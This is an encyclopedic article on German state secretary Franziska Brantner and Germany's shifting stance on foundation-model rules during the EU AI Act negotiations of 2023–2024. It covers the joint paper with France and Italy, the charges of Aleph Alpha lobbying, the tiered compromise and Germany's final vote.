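# Franziska Brantner and Germany's position on regulating foundation models in the EU AI Act

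## Background: Brantner's office and the negotiations up to October 2023

Franziska Brantner, born in Lörrach in 1979, is a German Green politician who has co-led her party since November 2024. From December 2021 to May 2025 she was a parliamentary state secretary, roughly a junior minister, at the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (the Economy Ministry). During those years the European Union negotiated and passed the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence, which sets duties according to risk and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Brantner's position on the law drew notice because it seemed to put her at odds with other Greens. Green members of the European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that companies can use to build many applications. The ministry she spoke for, though led by a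 Green, resisted such rules, most openly in a joint paper with France and Italy in November 2023.

Brantner's background was in European and foreign policy. She sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2013, where she was the Green group's spokeswoman on foreign affairs, and then moved to the Bundestag, the German parliament. From 2017 she helped manage the Green group in the Bundestag and sat on the committee for European affairs. In 2021 she won the Heidelberg constituency and led the Greens' delegation in the coalition talks on Europe. She took up her post under the new economy minister, Robert Habeck, on 8 December 2021 and was responsible for European affairs, trade policy and digitisation.

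### What a parliamentary state secretary can decide

A parliamentary state secretary has no seat in the cabinet and supports a federal minister, who sets the tasks, as the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, explained in *Auswirkungen des Verlusts des Bundestagsmandats auf Bundesminister und Parlamentarische Staatssekretäre* (2013). The chancellor needs the minister's agreement to propose anyone for the job, because the role depends on personal trust. It requires no specialist knowledge, and the research service describes the criteria for appointment as political.

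Much of a parliamentary state secretary's work is speaking for the minister. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Staatssekretäre* (2022), a chapter of its data handbook, they answer most of the oral questions members put to the government. Brantner's ministry had three parliamentary state secretaries.

Brantner could argue for a position inside the ministry and defend it outside, but the decision belonged to Habeck and, on European laws, to the coalition as a whole. Her statements in office are therefore good evidence of the ministry's position but weaker evidence of her own convictions, since a state secretary who disagrees with her minister has little room to say so in public. There is little evidence of even this kind from the months before November 2023. The Economy Ministry sent the Bundestag two long written answers on the AI Act that summer and autumn on behalf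 of the whole government, but they name no politician as their author and do not show what Brantner herself thought.

### Three ministries, three parties

The Economy Ministry shared the lead on the AI Act with the Justice Ministry. This arrangement resulted from a decree that Chancellor Olaf Scholz of the Social Democrats (SPD) issued on taking office. The decree redistributed digital policy among the ministries, as the opposition recalled in questions that the federal government answered the following April (Bundesregierung, 2022). The Ministry for Digital Affairs and Transport, under Volker Wissing of the liberal FDP, presented the agreed German position in the Telecommunications Council, the meeting of EU ministers responsible for the draft. The government confirmed in *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (Bundesregierung, 2024) that the Economy and Justice ministries still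 shared the lead after the law had come into force.

Habeck was a Green, while Wissing and the justice minister, Marco Buschmann, belonged to the liberal FDP. Habeck's ministry could not write the German position without the agreement of Buschmann's, and Wissing then presented that position in Brussels. When German ministries disagree, the government customarily abstains in the Council of member states, and in votes that require a qualified majority, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

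In July 2023, the Christian Democrats, the largest opposition group, blamed quarrels among all three governing parties for Germany's small influence in the negotiations. Their motion, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), also noted that Wissing had warned in public since January 2023 against building the law mainly on prohibitions. The Christian Democrats had a political interest in stressing the quarrels, but the government's own answers support part of their complaint. In late August 2023, some ten weeks after the European Parliament had adopted its position, the Bundesregierung (2023) was still deciding whether developers should have to disclose copyrighted training data and how to classify software intended to recognise emotions.

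### Risk by use, and models without a fixed use

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as product regulation, with duties that increase with the harm a product's use could do. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, where an authority rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it in some unrelated matter. It allows high-risk systems under strict conditions. Annex III lists most of these systems by area, including education, recruitment, law enforcement and the courts. Whoever puts a high-risk system on the market must manage its risks, check the data behind it, document how it works, and make it robust and secure. A third group of systems carries only transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes. The rest stay largely free of new obligations.

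A system's risk class thus depends on what people use it for, and hardly at all on the technique inside it. For example, the draft that the member states had agreed gave a program that translates documents for information as an example of a system that is not high-risk, even in an area that Annex III covers.

A foundation model does not fit such a scheme because it has no set purpose. The same language model can draft a birthday invitation or sort asylum files. When the Left party asked whether foundation models should count as high-risk, the German government replied that for the time being it did not think so, because they lacked the concrete purpose that could put them on the list. It also rejected a blanket high-risk label for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. It added that any requirements had to be proportionate and workable along the supply chain, and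 should not lead developers in Europe to take a wait-and-see approach.

Two experts who wrote to the Bundestag's digital committee for a hearing in May 2023 drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap. In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, written for ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, Catelijne Muller (2023) proposed borrowing the concept of reasonably foreseeable use from product safety law. A model would count as high-risk if its developer could foresee that customers would put it into high-risk systems. Muller argued that a flaw in one widely used model spreads to the many products built on it, so the standard for such models should if anything be higher.

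In *Stellungnahme*, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) compared models to screws. A manufacturer need not make every screw to spacecraft standards; the strict rules apply to the screws that go into a spacecraft. Hacker argued that it would be nearly impossible for a developer to assess every possible high-risk use of a general model, and that much of the work would go into uses that never come about. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a spacecraft builder can test a screw before fitting it, while a company that licenses a language model can test how it behaves but usually cannot see what went into it.

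### One example: a recruitment tool

Suppose a small firm sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, using a language model licensed from a large developer. Annex III lists recruitment, so the tool is high-risk whatever model it runs on.

Some duties clearly suit the firm, as the tool's provider. It knows what the tool is for, and it can test whether the ranking changes between two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or surname. It can also write instructions for employers, make sure that a person can overrule the ranking, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

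If the test shows that the tool ranks women below men with the same record, the cause may lie in the model's training data, which the firm has never seen. The firm can adjust the tool, train the model further on its own examples or look for another supplier, but it cannot examine the original data or document how the developer chose them. Those duties suit the developer, as does protecting the model itself against attack. However, the developer may not know that anyone is using its product to rank job applicants.

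Muller went through the high-risk requirements one by one. She found few that a developer would struggle to meet without knowing how its model would be used, and several that only the developer could meet. She argued that if the law left everything to downstream firms, small companies would carry too heavy a burden and depend entirely on the developer's goodwill. Despite his objections, Hacker also wanted developers to be responsible for selected duties on data and for cybersecurity. He would have tied risk assessment to the actual use and given firms like the one in the example a right to the information they need from the developer. Their positions were closer than their slogans suggested, but they disagreed on whether the developer must assess risks before anyone has settled on a use.

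The employer, the third party in the example, may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the resulting duties, if it skips the specialised tool and has a general chatbot rank the applicants. The German federal government explained that, under the member states' draft, a school that used a general system for one of the educational purposes on the high-risk list would become a provider. The same would apply to a personnel department.

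### The positions before November 2023

The Commission, the Council of member states and the European Parliament had to agree on the law in a negotiation known as the trilogue. The Council had settled its position on 6 December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. It referred to "general-purpose AI systems", meaning systems for widely applicable functions such as recognising speech, answering questions or translating. If such a system could be used as a high-risk system or as part of one, its provider was to meet high-risk requirements. Under Article 4b, the provider was to read "intended purpose" in those requirements as "possible use". The Commission was to work out the details later.

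Readers disagreed about what this meant. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion thought it kept generative AI largely out of the law for the time being, since the Commission would first have to study the effects and consult. Hacker thought the same articles imposed duties that hardly any developer could meet, because they required an analysis of every high-risk use a model might have. Both readings have some merit, because the duties were heavy as written but their content had not yet been specified. Germany voted for the text but said in a statement for the minutes that it saw room for improvement. The vote and the statement remained the basis of the German position throughout 2023.

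Parliament adopted its text on 14 June 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the debate over the previous half year. Its new Article 28b regulated foundation models directly, whatever their later use. The responsible committees' May draft of the article would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the involvement of independent experts. Developers would also have had to check their data sources for suitability and bias, and keep the model secure and predictable throughout its life. Those building generative models would have had to make clear that users were dealing with AI, guard against unlawful output and disclose copyrighted material in their training data.

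For the recruitment tool, this would have made the developer responsible for the model from the start and the firm responsible for the tool. Parliament also wanted cooperation along the supply chain so that the firm could get the information it needed. Hacker thought the draft was a step in the right direction but objected that it effectively treated foundation models as high-risk. He expected large companies to cope with these duties and small or open-source developers to give up, which would leave the market more concentrated.

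By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing a tiered approach to get around that objection, with stricter duties for the most powerful models than for the rest. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion had already proposed a version of this in its July motion, asking that the documentation duties of Article 28b apply only to very large developers, identified by clear criteria and named on a list. Tiers would spare small developers, but someone would have to set the threshold. They also would not satisfy anyone who objects in principle to regulating a model apart from its use, because the developer of a top-tier model would have the same duties even if every customer used it for low-risk purposes.

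The German government leaned towards that objection of principle. Its second written answer, *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*, dated 25 October 2023, replied to questions from the far-right AfD about Parliament's draft. The government wrote that regulation should start primarily with the application, since a model's inherent risks become real only there. It listed errors, hate speech, disinformation and discrimination among those risks. It now also had a view on training data, welcoming transparency in principle as long as developers could reasonably comply and keep their legitimate secrets. It did not support a duty to open interfaces for independent researchers.

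In that answer, the German government took no position on tiers and reserved the right to change its stance at short notice, particularly on generative AI. The word "primarily" left room for some duties on the models themselves, and Germany had already voted for a Council text that contained such duties.

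## The joint paper of November 2023, Brantner's case for it and the objections

The trilogue negotiators came close to agreeing on tiers on 24 October 2023, a day before the German government gave the Bundestag an answer that took no position on them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Spain, which held the Council presidency, presented a draft on 5 November. The draft would have required all developers of foundation models to document what their models could and could not do and to show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and accept audits. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted to leave that to the Commission, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself.

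Then Germany, France and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and the talks broke down. Accounts differ on the day. Taylor Wessing placed the clash on Thursday 9 November, in a Council working party. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) put it on the Friday, when Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, also spoke of a Friday in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Since a Council working party consists of national officials, the governments probably objected there on Thursday and Parliament's side left the next day. Zenner said he would have given the law at most a 10 per cent chance when they left, but was back to fifty-fifty by the following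 Wednesday.

It is also unclear how far Germany led the resistance. IAPP named France and Germany together, but Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) described French opposition that Germany and Italy came to support.

Germany had already said in the October answer that regulation should start primarily with the application, so Taylor Wessing's description of the three governments' move as a sudden U-turn is only partly right for Germany. On 8 November, before the talks collapsed, the FDP politician Maximilian Funke-Kaiser thanked the Economy Ministry in the Bundestag's Digital Committee for a German statement against overregulating foundation models. The minutes, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), show that Anna Christmann, a Green member of the Bundestag and the ministry's commissioner for the digital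 economy and start-ups, spoke for the ministry that day.

Christmann spoke for the ministry again on 15 November, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). She said that Germany wanted to separate the application of models from their development, and wanted rules on transparency and some general information for development. She added that there was agreement with Parliament on the need for transparency rules. Brantner does not appear as a speaker in the published minutes of either debate.

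### What the three governments proposed

France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They accepted regulation of general-purpose AI systems but not of the foundation models underlying them. For the models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process. The governments also rejected a two-tier approach.

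The mandatory part of the proposal was a model card, which every developer would have to publish for each foundation model. It would contain the information needed to understand how the model worked, what it could do and what its limits were. The governments listed as examples the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Best practice among developers would determine the details.

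An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check how developers used the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. A sanction system could follow after an observation period if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches, but only after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment. The governments did not say how long the period would last or who would set up the sanctions. Since the AI Act would contain no penalty, the EU would presumably have had to legislate again.

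The firm with the recruitment tool could have learned from a model card that the developer had found a bias against women in the model, and chosen another supplier. But it would have had no right to have the model fixed. A developer that truthfully described a badly biased model would have met the transparency requirements, and the later sanctions covered only breaches of those requirements.

The political scientist Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), saw little in the plan beyond lofty principles and no external check or sanction. His criticism goes too far, as the paper provided for publishing suspected violations. It also left room for inspections and penalties, though both depended on decisions the governments had put off.

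The card requirement applied to small developers as well as large ones. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a version of a Reuters report, gave a reason not found in the joint paper: customers might trust the smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the large, mostly American ones.

### What Brantner said about it

The fuller Reuters report, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* by Andreas Rinke (2023), contains Brantner's only known comments from those weeks on the joint paper. She said that it was crucial to harness the opportunities and limit the risks, and that the governments had developed a proposal that could balance the two aims in "a technological and legal terrain that has not yet been defined".

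The best-known line in the report came from Volker Wissing, the digital minister, not from Brantner. He said that the rules had to target uses of AI if Europe was to compete in "the top AI league worldwide". The report attributed a similar statement to the Economy Ministry, without naming anyone, that laws and state control should apply to the use of AI and not to AI itself.

Brantner's remark about opportunities and risks reveals little about her own thinking, because Christmann had told the Digital Committee three days before the joint paper that mentioning both was the government's clear line. Brantner had also defended that line in the Bundestag's October debate, where she spoke for the Economy Ministry and Michael Theurer of the FDP spoke for the digital ministry. According to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung*, the government showed unity in that debate.

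Her remark about undefined terrain points to a different argument from Wissing's. Wissing objected in principle to regulating the technology, so experience with foundation models would not answer his objection. Brantner's words suggest that because nobody yet knew which rules would work, Europe should start with documentation and could add binding duties once there was evidence about what worked. The joint paper contained both arguments, and Brantner defended the whole of it, so her choice of words does not show that she disagreed with Wissing. There is also no evidence of what she argued inside the ministry.

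### Does the risk lie in the application?

The digital industry association Bitkom made a strong point in favour of the principled argument when it backed the joint paper on 23 November. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, argued in Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), much as Hacker had in May, that the provider of a model cannot foresee everything that applications built on it will do, let alone prevent all of it. He also objected, with some plausibility, that tiers would measure a model's size, which is no guide to its risk.

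But this shows only that a developer should not be responsible for every use. The three governments implicitly accepted that a developer can look for some defects without knowing its customers when they listed bias studies and red-teaming among the contents of a model card. If it makes sense to test the model itself, it seems reasonable to require the developer to act on the results.

The strongest objection to the joint paper concerns firms that build applications on other companies' models. Much of it comes from the German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 smaller companies and start-ups and agreed with the governments on 30 November that the law should concentrate on high-risk applications. It also reported that members building such applications on others' models worry that, without enough documentation from the developer, they will face costly compliance work, if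 they can do it at all, and still carry a liability risk they cannot manage. Many will then decide not to use the technology.

The association also saw a danger that weak documentation could drive customers towards the largest companies, which can afford to promise to cover customers' legal costs if a model's output gets them into trouble. Small European developers usually can't. If so, sparing developers might have hurt the European companies the joint paper was meant to help.

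The association's conclusion therefore differed from the governments'. It opposed tiers, partly because it considered a threshold based on computing power too inflexible, but it wanted a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for clearly defined developers. It also supported the spirit of a compromise that would give developers obligations to the firms that build on their models.

Bareis put the downstream objection more sharply, writing that the three governments would shift all the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of users, public agencies and smaller firms. "All" is an exaggeration, because developers would have had to produce the cards. But the recruitment firm would still have been liable for a flaw that it could read about but had no way to remove.

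At a Science Media Center (2023) briefing on 7 December, an expert raised another weakness of self-regulation, which is that a company can leave when it loses interest, as Twitter had done under Elon Musk. The model cards were supposed to be compulsory, so developers could not have opted out of them. But the governments called the cards "the mandatory element" of their scheme, which suggests that the rest of a code would have been voluntary.

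Brantner's argument from uncertainty holds up better against these objections than Wissing's, because it does not depend on the claim that models carry no risk of their own, and untested rules can do damage, particularly to small developers. Its weak point is the design of the trial period, in which the governments proposed to watch whether developers filled in their model cards. That would have taught them little about whether the models were safe or whether downstream firms could cope.

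### Aleph Alpha and the charge of industry influence

Critics suspected that the German position had less to do with these arguments than with the interests of Aleph Alpha, a German start-up led by Jonas Andrulis. The company developed its own foundation models and had recently won funding commitments of 500 million dollars. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral feared that strict rules would disadvantage them against American and Chinese competitors. The firm stated as fact that the three governments had changed course under pressure from such companies.

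The most specific evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. It drew on Aleph Alpha papers, obtained by the German organisation LobbyControl, in which the company insisted that the law should regulate the application of AI models, not the models themselves. Andrulis was also a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg in August 2023, where he met the entire government, including Habeck. In October, officials from the three countries met representatives of the tech industry at a summit on AI. The group thought Habeck sounded like a spokesperson for the industry afterwards.

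Aleph Alpha had joined the official lobby register on 17 August 2023, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023). For that year the company declared lobbying costs of between 30,001 and 40,000 euros and about a third of a full-time post, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). These sums are tiny, but they reveal little about influence when the head of the company can put his case to the whole cabinet in person. There is also reason to treat the declarations with some caution, since the first entry put the number of people working on lobbying at 51 to 60.

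On 15 November, Joana Cotar, a member of the Bundestag without a party group, asked in the Digital Committee about criticism from Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who was about to chair an international expert panel on AI safety. Bengio had accused Germany and France, among others, of trying to torpedo the rules on general-purpose AI in order to support national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann replied for the ministry that Germany wanted to finish the negotiations quickly and secure the best conditions for developers of AI models in Europe. She said this was the government's position "and no other", and did not mention Aleph Alpha. Her answer more or less confirmed that the government aimed to help European developers, but left open whether any of them had shaped the policy.

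How Aleph Alpha answered the charge is unclear. Its CEO, Andrulis, called the AI Act "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse", MLex reported in *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*.

The similarity between the company's demand and the government's position is weaker evidence than Corporate Europe Observatory suggested. The Commission had built the whole law around applications in 2021, long before the Meseberg retreat. Larger lobbies also made the same case. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) called for measured regulation of the uses of AI in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023). Table.Media reported on 17 November that the BDI and its French counterpart MEDEF had written to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach. Corporate Europe Observatory itself had mainly blamed the American technology companies in *Byte by byte* (2023).

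The tiers would have placed the heaviest duties on the leading developers, most of them outside Europe, so a government that cared only about Aleph Alpha might have welcomed them. But the Spanish draft also contained documentation and copyright duties for everyone, and the German AI Association said that its own model developers were worried about the copyright rules. Industry pressure may well explain why the government had no position on tiers in late October but rejected them three weeks later. The published evidence shows that Aleph Alpha had access to the government and that the government agreed with it, which suggests but does not prove that the company influenced the ministry.

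Aleph Alpha had its registered address in Heidelberg, the city Brantner represented in the Bundestag. No known evidence connects this with her position on the AI Act. The company moved away from training foundation models in September 2024, and on 24 April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere announced that it would acquire Aleph Alpha, according to the company profile *Aleph Alpha*.

### Greens, experts and data protection authorities

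Members of Brantner's party took different positions on foundation models. At the Digital Committee's meeting on 8 November, its chair, the Green politician Tabea Rößner, praised the Green group in the European Parliament for its "very good proposals" on the subject and said that her own group supported them. She said the Green MEPs wanted a risk-based approach similar to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which places extra duties on the largest ones. The comparison suggests they wanted something like the tiers that a ministry under a Green minister rejected ten days later.

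Rößner, too, rejected the strictest option, the Left party's proposal to classify all foundation models as high-risk, and favoured a balanced and more flexible solution. She argued that clear rules give companies the legal certainty they need to use AI at all, and so did not see regulation as mainly a burden. Brantner could have agreed with most of this, but Rößner's position differed from the joint paper's on whether the law itself should bind developers and whether the most powerful models needed stricter rules.

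Criticism from outside politics grew towards the end of the month. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that, if the law left out foundation models, a weakened or failed AI Act would be "a historic failure", as quoted by Bareis. The next day Amnesty International urged the three governments not to undermine the law. Its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). On 30 November Table.Media reported that the German data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation and wanted rules for foundation models. Their opposition was more awkward for Berlin than Amnesty's because they were public authorities with experience of enforcing digital rules.

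The joint paper had met with immediate hostility in Brussels, where a Parliament official, speaking to Euractiv, called it "a declaration of war". But Parliament could not outvote the three governments. Table.Media reported on 21 November that, with Germany, France and Italy opposed, statutory rules for foundation models would probably not win a qualified majority in the Council.

According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's compromise text of 19 November adopted the model cards but made them a legal duty, and kept additional obligations for models that posed a systemic risk. Computing power would be the initial measure of that risk. The negotiators discussed the text on 21 November but did not agree, and had until the trilogue on 6 December to do so.

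## The compromise and Germany's approval, December 2023 to August 2024

The trilogue negotiators reached a provisional political agreement on 8 December 2023, after about a day and a half of talks. They settled the rules for foundation models within 22 hours and then got stuck on police use of AI, according to Bertuzzi (2024), who followed the negotiations for Euractiv. The agreement included the tiered approach that Germany, France and Italy had rejected in their joint paper three weeks earlier. It also included codes of practice, which the German government later presented as its own success.

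### What the law asks of developers

The final law uses the term general-purpose AI models for what most people in 2023 had called foundation models. Article 53 requires every developer to document how it built and tested its model, and to give firms that build on the model the information they need to understand what it can and cannot do. Developers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses a systemic risk, but the copyright duties still apply to them.

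Systemic risk here means a risk that comes with the most capable models and could do damage across the EU. Developers of these models must also test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the upper tier, for instance because it has a great many users.

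| | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | A public model card | Documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| Extra duties for the most powerful models | None | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| Role of codes | They replace statutory rules | They help developers show that they comply with the law |
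| Sanctions | None at first | Fines, from August 2026 |

Germany lost on tiers, binding duties and sanctions. The codes survived, but now developers can use them to show that they meet duties the law already imposes, until European standards are ready. A company that abandons a code still has those duties and must prove compliance another way, which removes one of the main weaknesses of self-regulation.

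The firm with the recruitment tool gained a legal right to information about the model it licenses, but these rules still do not require the developer of an ordinary model to correct a bias it has found and described. In that respect, the rules kept the idea behind the joint paper for all but the largest models.

The compromise is also fairly close to what Philipp Hacker had recommended to the Bundestag in May 2023. The law gives downstream firms a right to information, which he had asked for, and does not make developers assess every high-risk use of a general model. Hacker had wanted the cybersecurity duty to apply to developers in general, but the law limits it to the upper tier.

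### Brantner before the Digital Committee

On 13 December the government reported to the Bundestag's Digital Committee on the agreement and the joint paper. Anna Christmann had spoken for the Economy Ministry in November, but this time Brantner did, alongside Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a senior Justice Ministry official. The minutes, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), are the fullest known record of her defending Germany's position on foundation models. Her assessment was provisional because neither ministry had the complete text of the agreement yet.

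Brantner said the result on foundation models was "very close" to what Germany had put forward, and admitted that the ministry had feared worse in the weeks before. Parsa Marvi of the SPD reminded her that the three governments had at first not wanted foundation models in the law at all. Brantner replied that this had never been Germany's approach. She said Germany had wanted smaller developers to implement the rules through codes of practice, and that the negotiators had adopted exactly that for models without systemic risk.

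The first part of her answer is fair, since the joint paper would have made model cards compulsory. But Brantner described the paper as if it had asked for the compromise, when the three governments had proposed codes for all developers, large and small, and had explicitly rejected tiers.

She did something similar when the Christian Democrat Thomas Jarzombek complained that the deal buried foundation models in bureaucracy. She answered that the deal imposed only transparency duties, which codes would spell out at first and standards later, and that this was "exactly the proposal" Germany had made. Her answer is a reasonable summary of the lower tier, but it leaves out the upper one, which contains the duties Germany had tried to prevent with the joint paper.

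Reinhard Brandl, another Christian Democrat, thought that most of the joint paper had not made it into the result. Brantner disagreed, saying the paper had made a very noticeable difference compared with where Parliament and the Council had started. The assessment depends largely on which earlier text is used for comparison. The final law requires far less of most developers than Parliament's text of June 2023 did, but it closely resembles the Spanish draft of 5 November, which the three governments had blocked. The joint paper may have strengthened the codes and helped remove the audits in the Spanish draft, but Parliament had begun making concessions before the paper existed.

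Brandl also asked who had written it. "Well, France, Germany and Italy," Brantner replied, and explained that the initiative had started in Rome at a meeting between Habeck and the French and Italian economy ministers. Meyer-Cabri insisted that the paper belonged to the whole government and not to one ministry, which can be true even if the economy ministers started the initiative.

Her best argument was about how quickly the rules could be changed. She thought it right that the law did not permanently fix the boundary between the tiers, and she hoped that codes would be easier to revise than legislation, which was why Germany had pushed for them. Her November remark about undefined terrain was similar, but she was now applying the argument to a law with binding duties.

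She also praised the transparency duties because small companies with high-risk products carry the liability and need information from the developer. The German AI Association had raised the same concern two weeks earlier.

### The coalition dispute before the vote

Brantner told the committee that although people always said the coalition only quarrelled, the work with the Justice Ministry on this law had gone excellently. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, addressed the same committee later that afternoon and was much less enthusiastic. He would not judge the result until he had it in writing. He still objected to regulating the technology itself, arguing that nobody could tell how far rules for such a fast-moving field would reach, and that development might move abroad if the rules turned out not to fit.

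In January this difference became an open dispute. Table.Media reported on 12 January that the FDP in the European Parliament rejected the compromise and that Germany's vote was uncertain. On 22 January the Economy Ministry sent the Bundestag the government's answer, *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*. In it the government promised only to examine the result in detail, and repeated that regulation should start where risks concretely arise. Two days later Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency from Spain, presented the final text for the member states to accept or reject.

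If the ministries had failed to agree, Germany would probably have abstained, which would have counted as a vote against the law. To block it, opponents needed at least four member states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together had nearly half the population, so one more government would have been enough. Bertuzzi reported that France was looking for allies to win concessions or even reject the deal.

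The Chancellery had stepped in by 29 January. According to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024), the SPD and the Greens supported the compromise, while the FDP resisted it, above all in Wissing's ministry. The FDP also led the Justice Ministry, however, and Meyer-Cabri had defended much of the result on that ministry's behalf in December.

Some of the law's critics in industry also feared what would happen if it did not pass. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2024) objected to the law's definition of AI, but on 26 January it asked whether the law's failure might do more damage than its flaws. The European elections were due in June, and companies might have faced months of uncertainty while a new Commission took office.

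Wissing gave up his opposition on 30 January, and the Economy and Justice ministries announced that Germany would vote yes. *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers, 2024), a Reuters report, noted that he called the outcome "an acceptable compromise" and said he had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized businesses, but gave no details. The improvements can hardly have been large changes to the law, because the negotiators had already closed its operative articles. Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024) quoted him as promising to use "the maximum scope" in implementation to avoid double regulation, so he may have won assurances about how Germany would apply the law. Bertuzzi gives a simpler explanation for the retreat, which is that Wissing was isolated in the coalition and had to drop his reservations.

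Germany's decision also greatly reduced the risk that the act would be blocked in Brussels, Mangin reported in *Artificial intelligence* for Agence Europe. On 2 February the 27 member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously, although France attached conditions. Parliament approved it in March, and the member states gave their formal approval on 21 May, according to Foo (2024) in *EU countries back landmark artificial intelligence rules*.

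The Economy Ministry (BMWK, 2024) quoted Habeck and the justice minister, Marco Buschmann, but not Brantner, in its statement on the February vote. Habeck said the balancing act between AI's potential and its risks had succeeded. The ministry attributed the limited and fairly simple duties for general-purpose models partly to the German government's efforts.

Brantner is not known to have commented publicly on the January dispute, and there is no evidence of what she did to end it. She had welcomed the agreement in December and her party supported it, so she very probably wanted Germany to vote yes. But that month she had also agreed with Wissing that it was better to keep negotiating than to accept a bad result.

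### Legal certainty and "Made in Germany"

Shortly before the law was formally adopted in 2024, Brantner defended it at greater length in an interview with the news site ntv.de. An English version, Aussiedlerbote's *"Germany-made" could be a trusted mark for artificial intelligence*, is a machine translation, so it conveys the substance of her answers but not her exact wording.

The interviewer asked whether 900 pages of rules would stifle the European market. (The figure probably comes from the negotiators' working document, which set several versions of the text side by side; the law is much shorter.) Brantner conceded that the risk-based approach was complicated, but said that a law that banned AI or allowed everything would have been shorter and worse. She argued that the law created legal certainty and would give Europe one large market with common standards, whereas American companies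 faced different rules in different parts of their country. She thought German companies could build on their reputation for reliability, and that "Made in Germany" might become a mark of quality for AI as well. She saw the best prospects in industry, where engineering firms could combine AI with their own expertise and production data.

She also presented copyright protection as an achievement. When asked whether companies such as OpenAI would have to reveal what data they had trained their models on, she said yes. If the translation is accurate, she overstated the law, which requires only a summary of the training content. She did not seem alarmed that some developers might withhold their models from Europe as a result, and preferred to wait and see.

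Legal certainty was a common argument by then. Tabea Rößner had used it in the Digital Committee, and Bitkom (2024) said in January that Germany's approval could improve certainty for companies, depending above all on how the authorities interpreted and applied the law. The idea of a quality mark was more ambitious because it assumed that customers would pay for AI that met European standards, and that European companies would meet those standards more easily than their larger American competitors. Neither assumption was clearly true for foundation models, though the case was stronger for industrial machinery, where German firms already had customers and data.

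In June 2024 Brantner's own ministry received a much gloomier assessment. The Economy Ministry's scientific advisory council, made up mostly of economics professors, warned in a letter that Europe's already very small share of the AI market might shrink further once the law was in force, and was especially worried about generative AI based on language models. The council agreed with Brantner that legal certainty was the law's most important contribution to innovation, but thought much of this certainty had yet to be created. It wanted the Commission to issue guidelines quickly and companies to be able to get a single binding decision, in advance, under all the European and German rules that applied to a project.

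The council and the government also differed on open source. The council considered openly available models the most realistic basis for European products and urged the government to press for the broadest reading of the open-source exemption. Brantner had told the Digital Committee in December that the government was critical of the exemption. She gave no reasons, and it is not clear whether the government later changed its position.

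By defending the law, Brantner abandoned the joint paper's rejection of tiers and its resistance to binding duties. Her own remarks from November 2023 are easier to reconcile with the law, because she had mentioned neither tiers nor binding duties. The codes of practice also left room to learn, as she had wanted.

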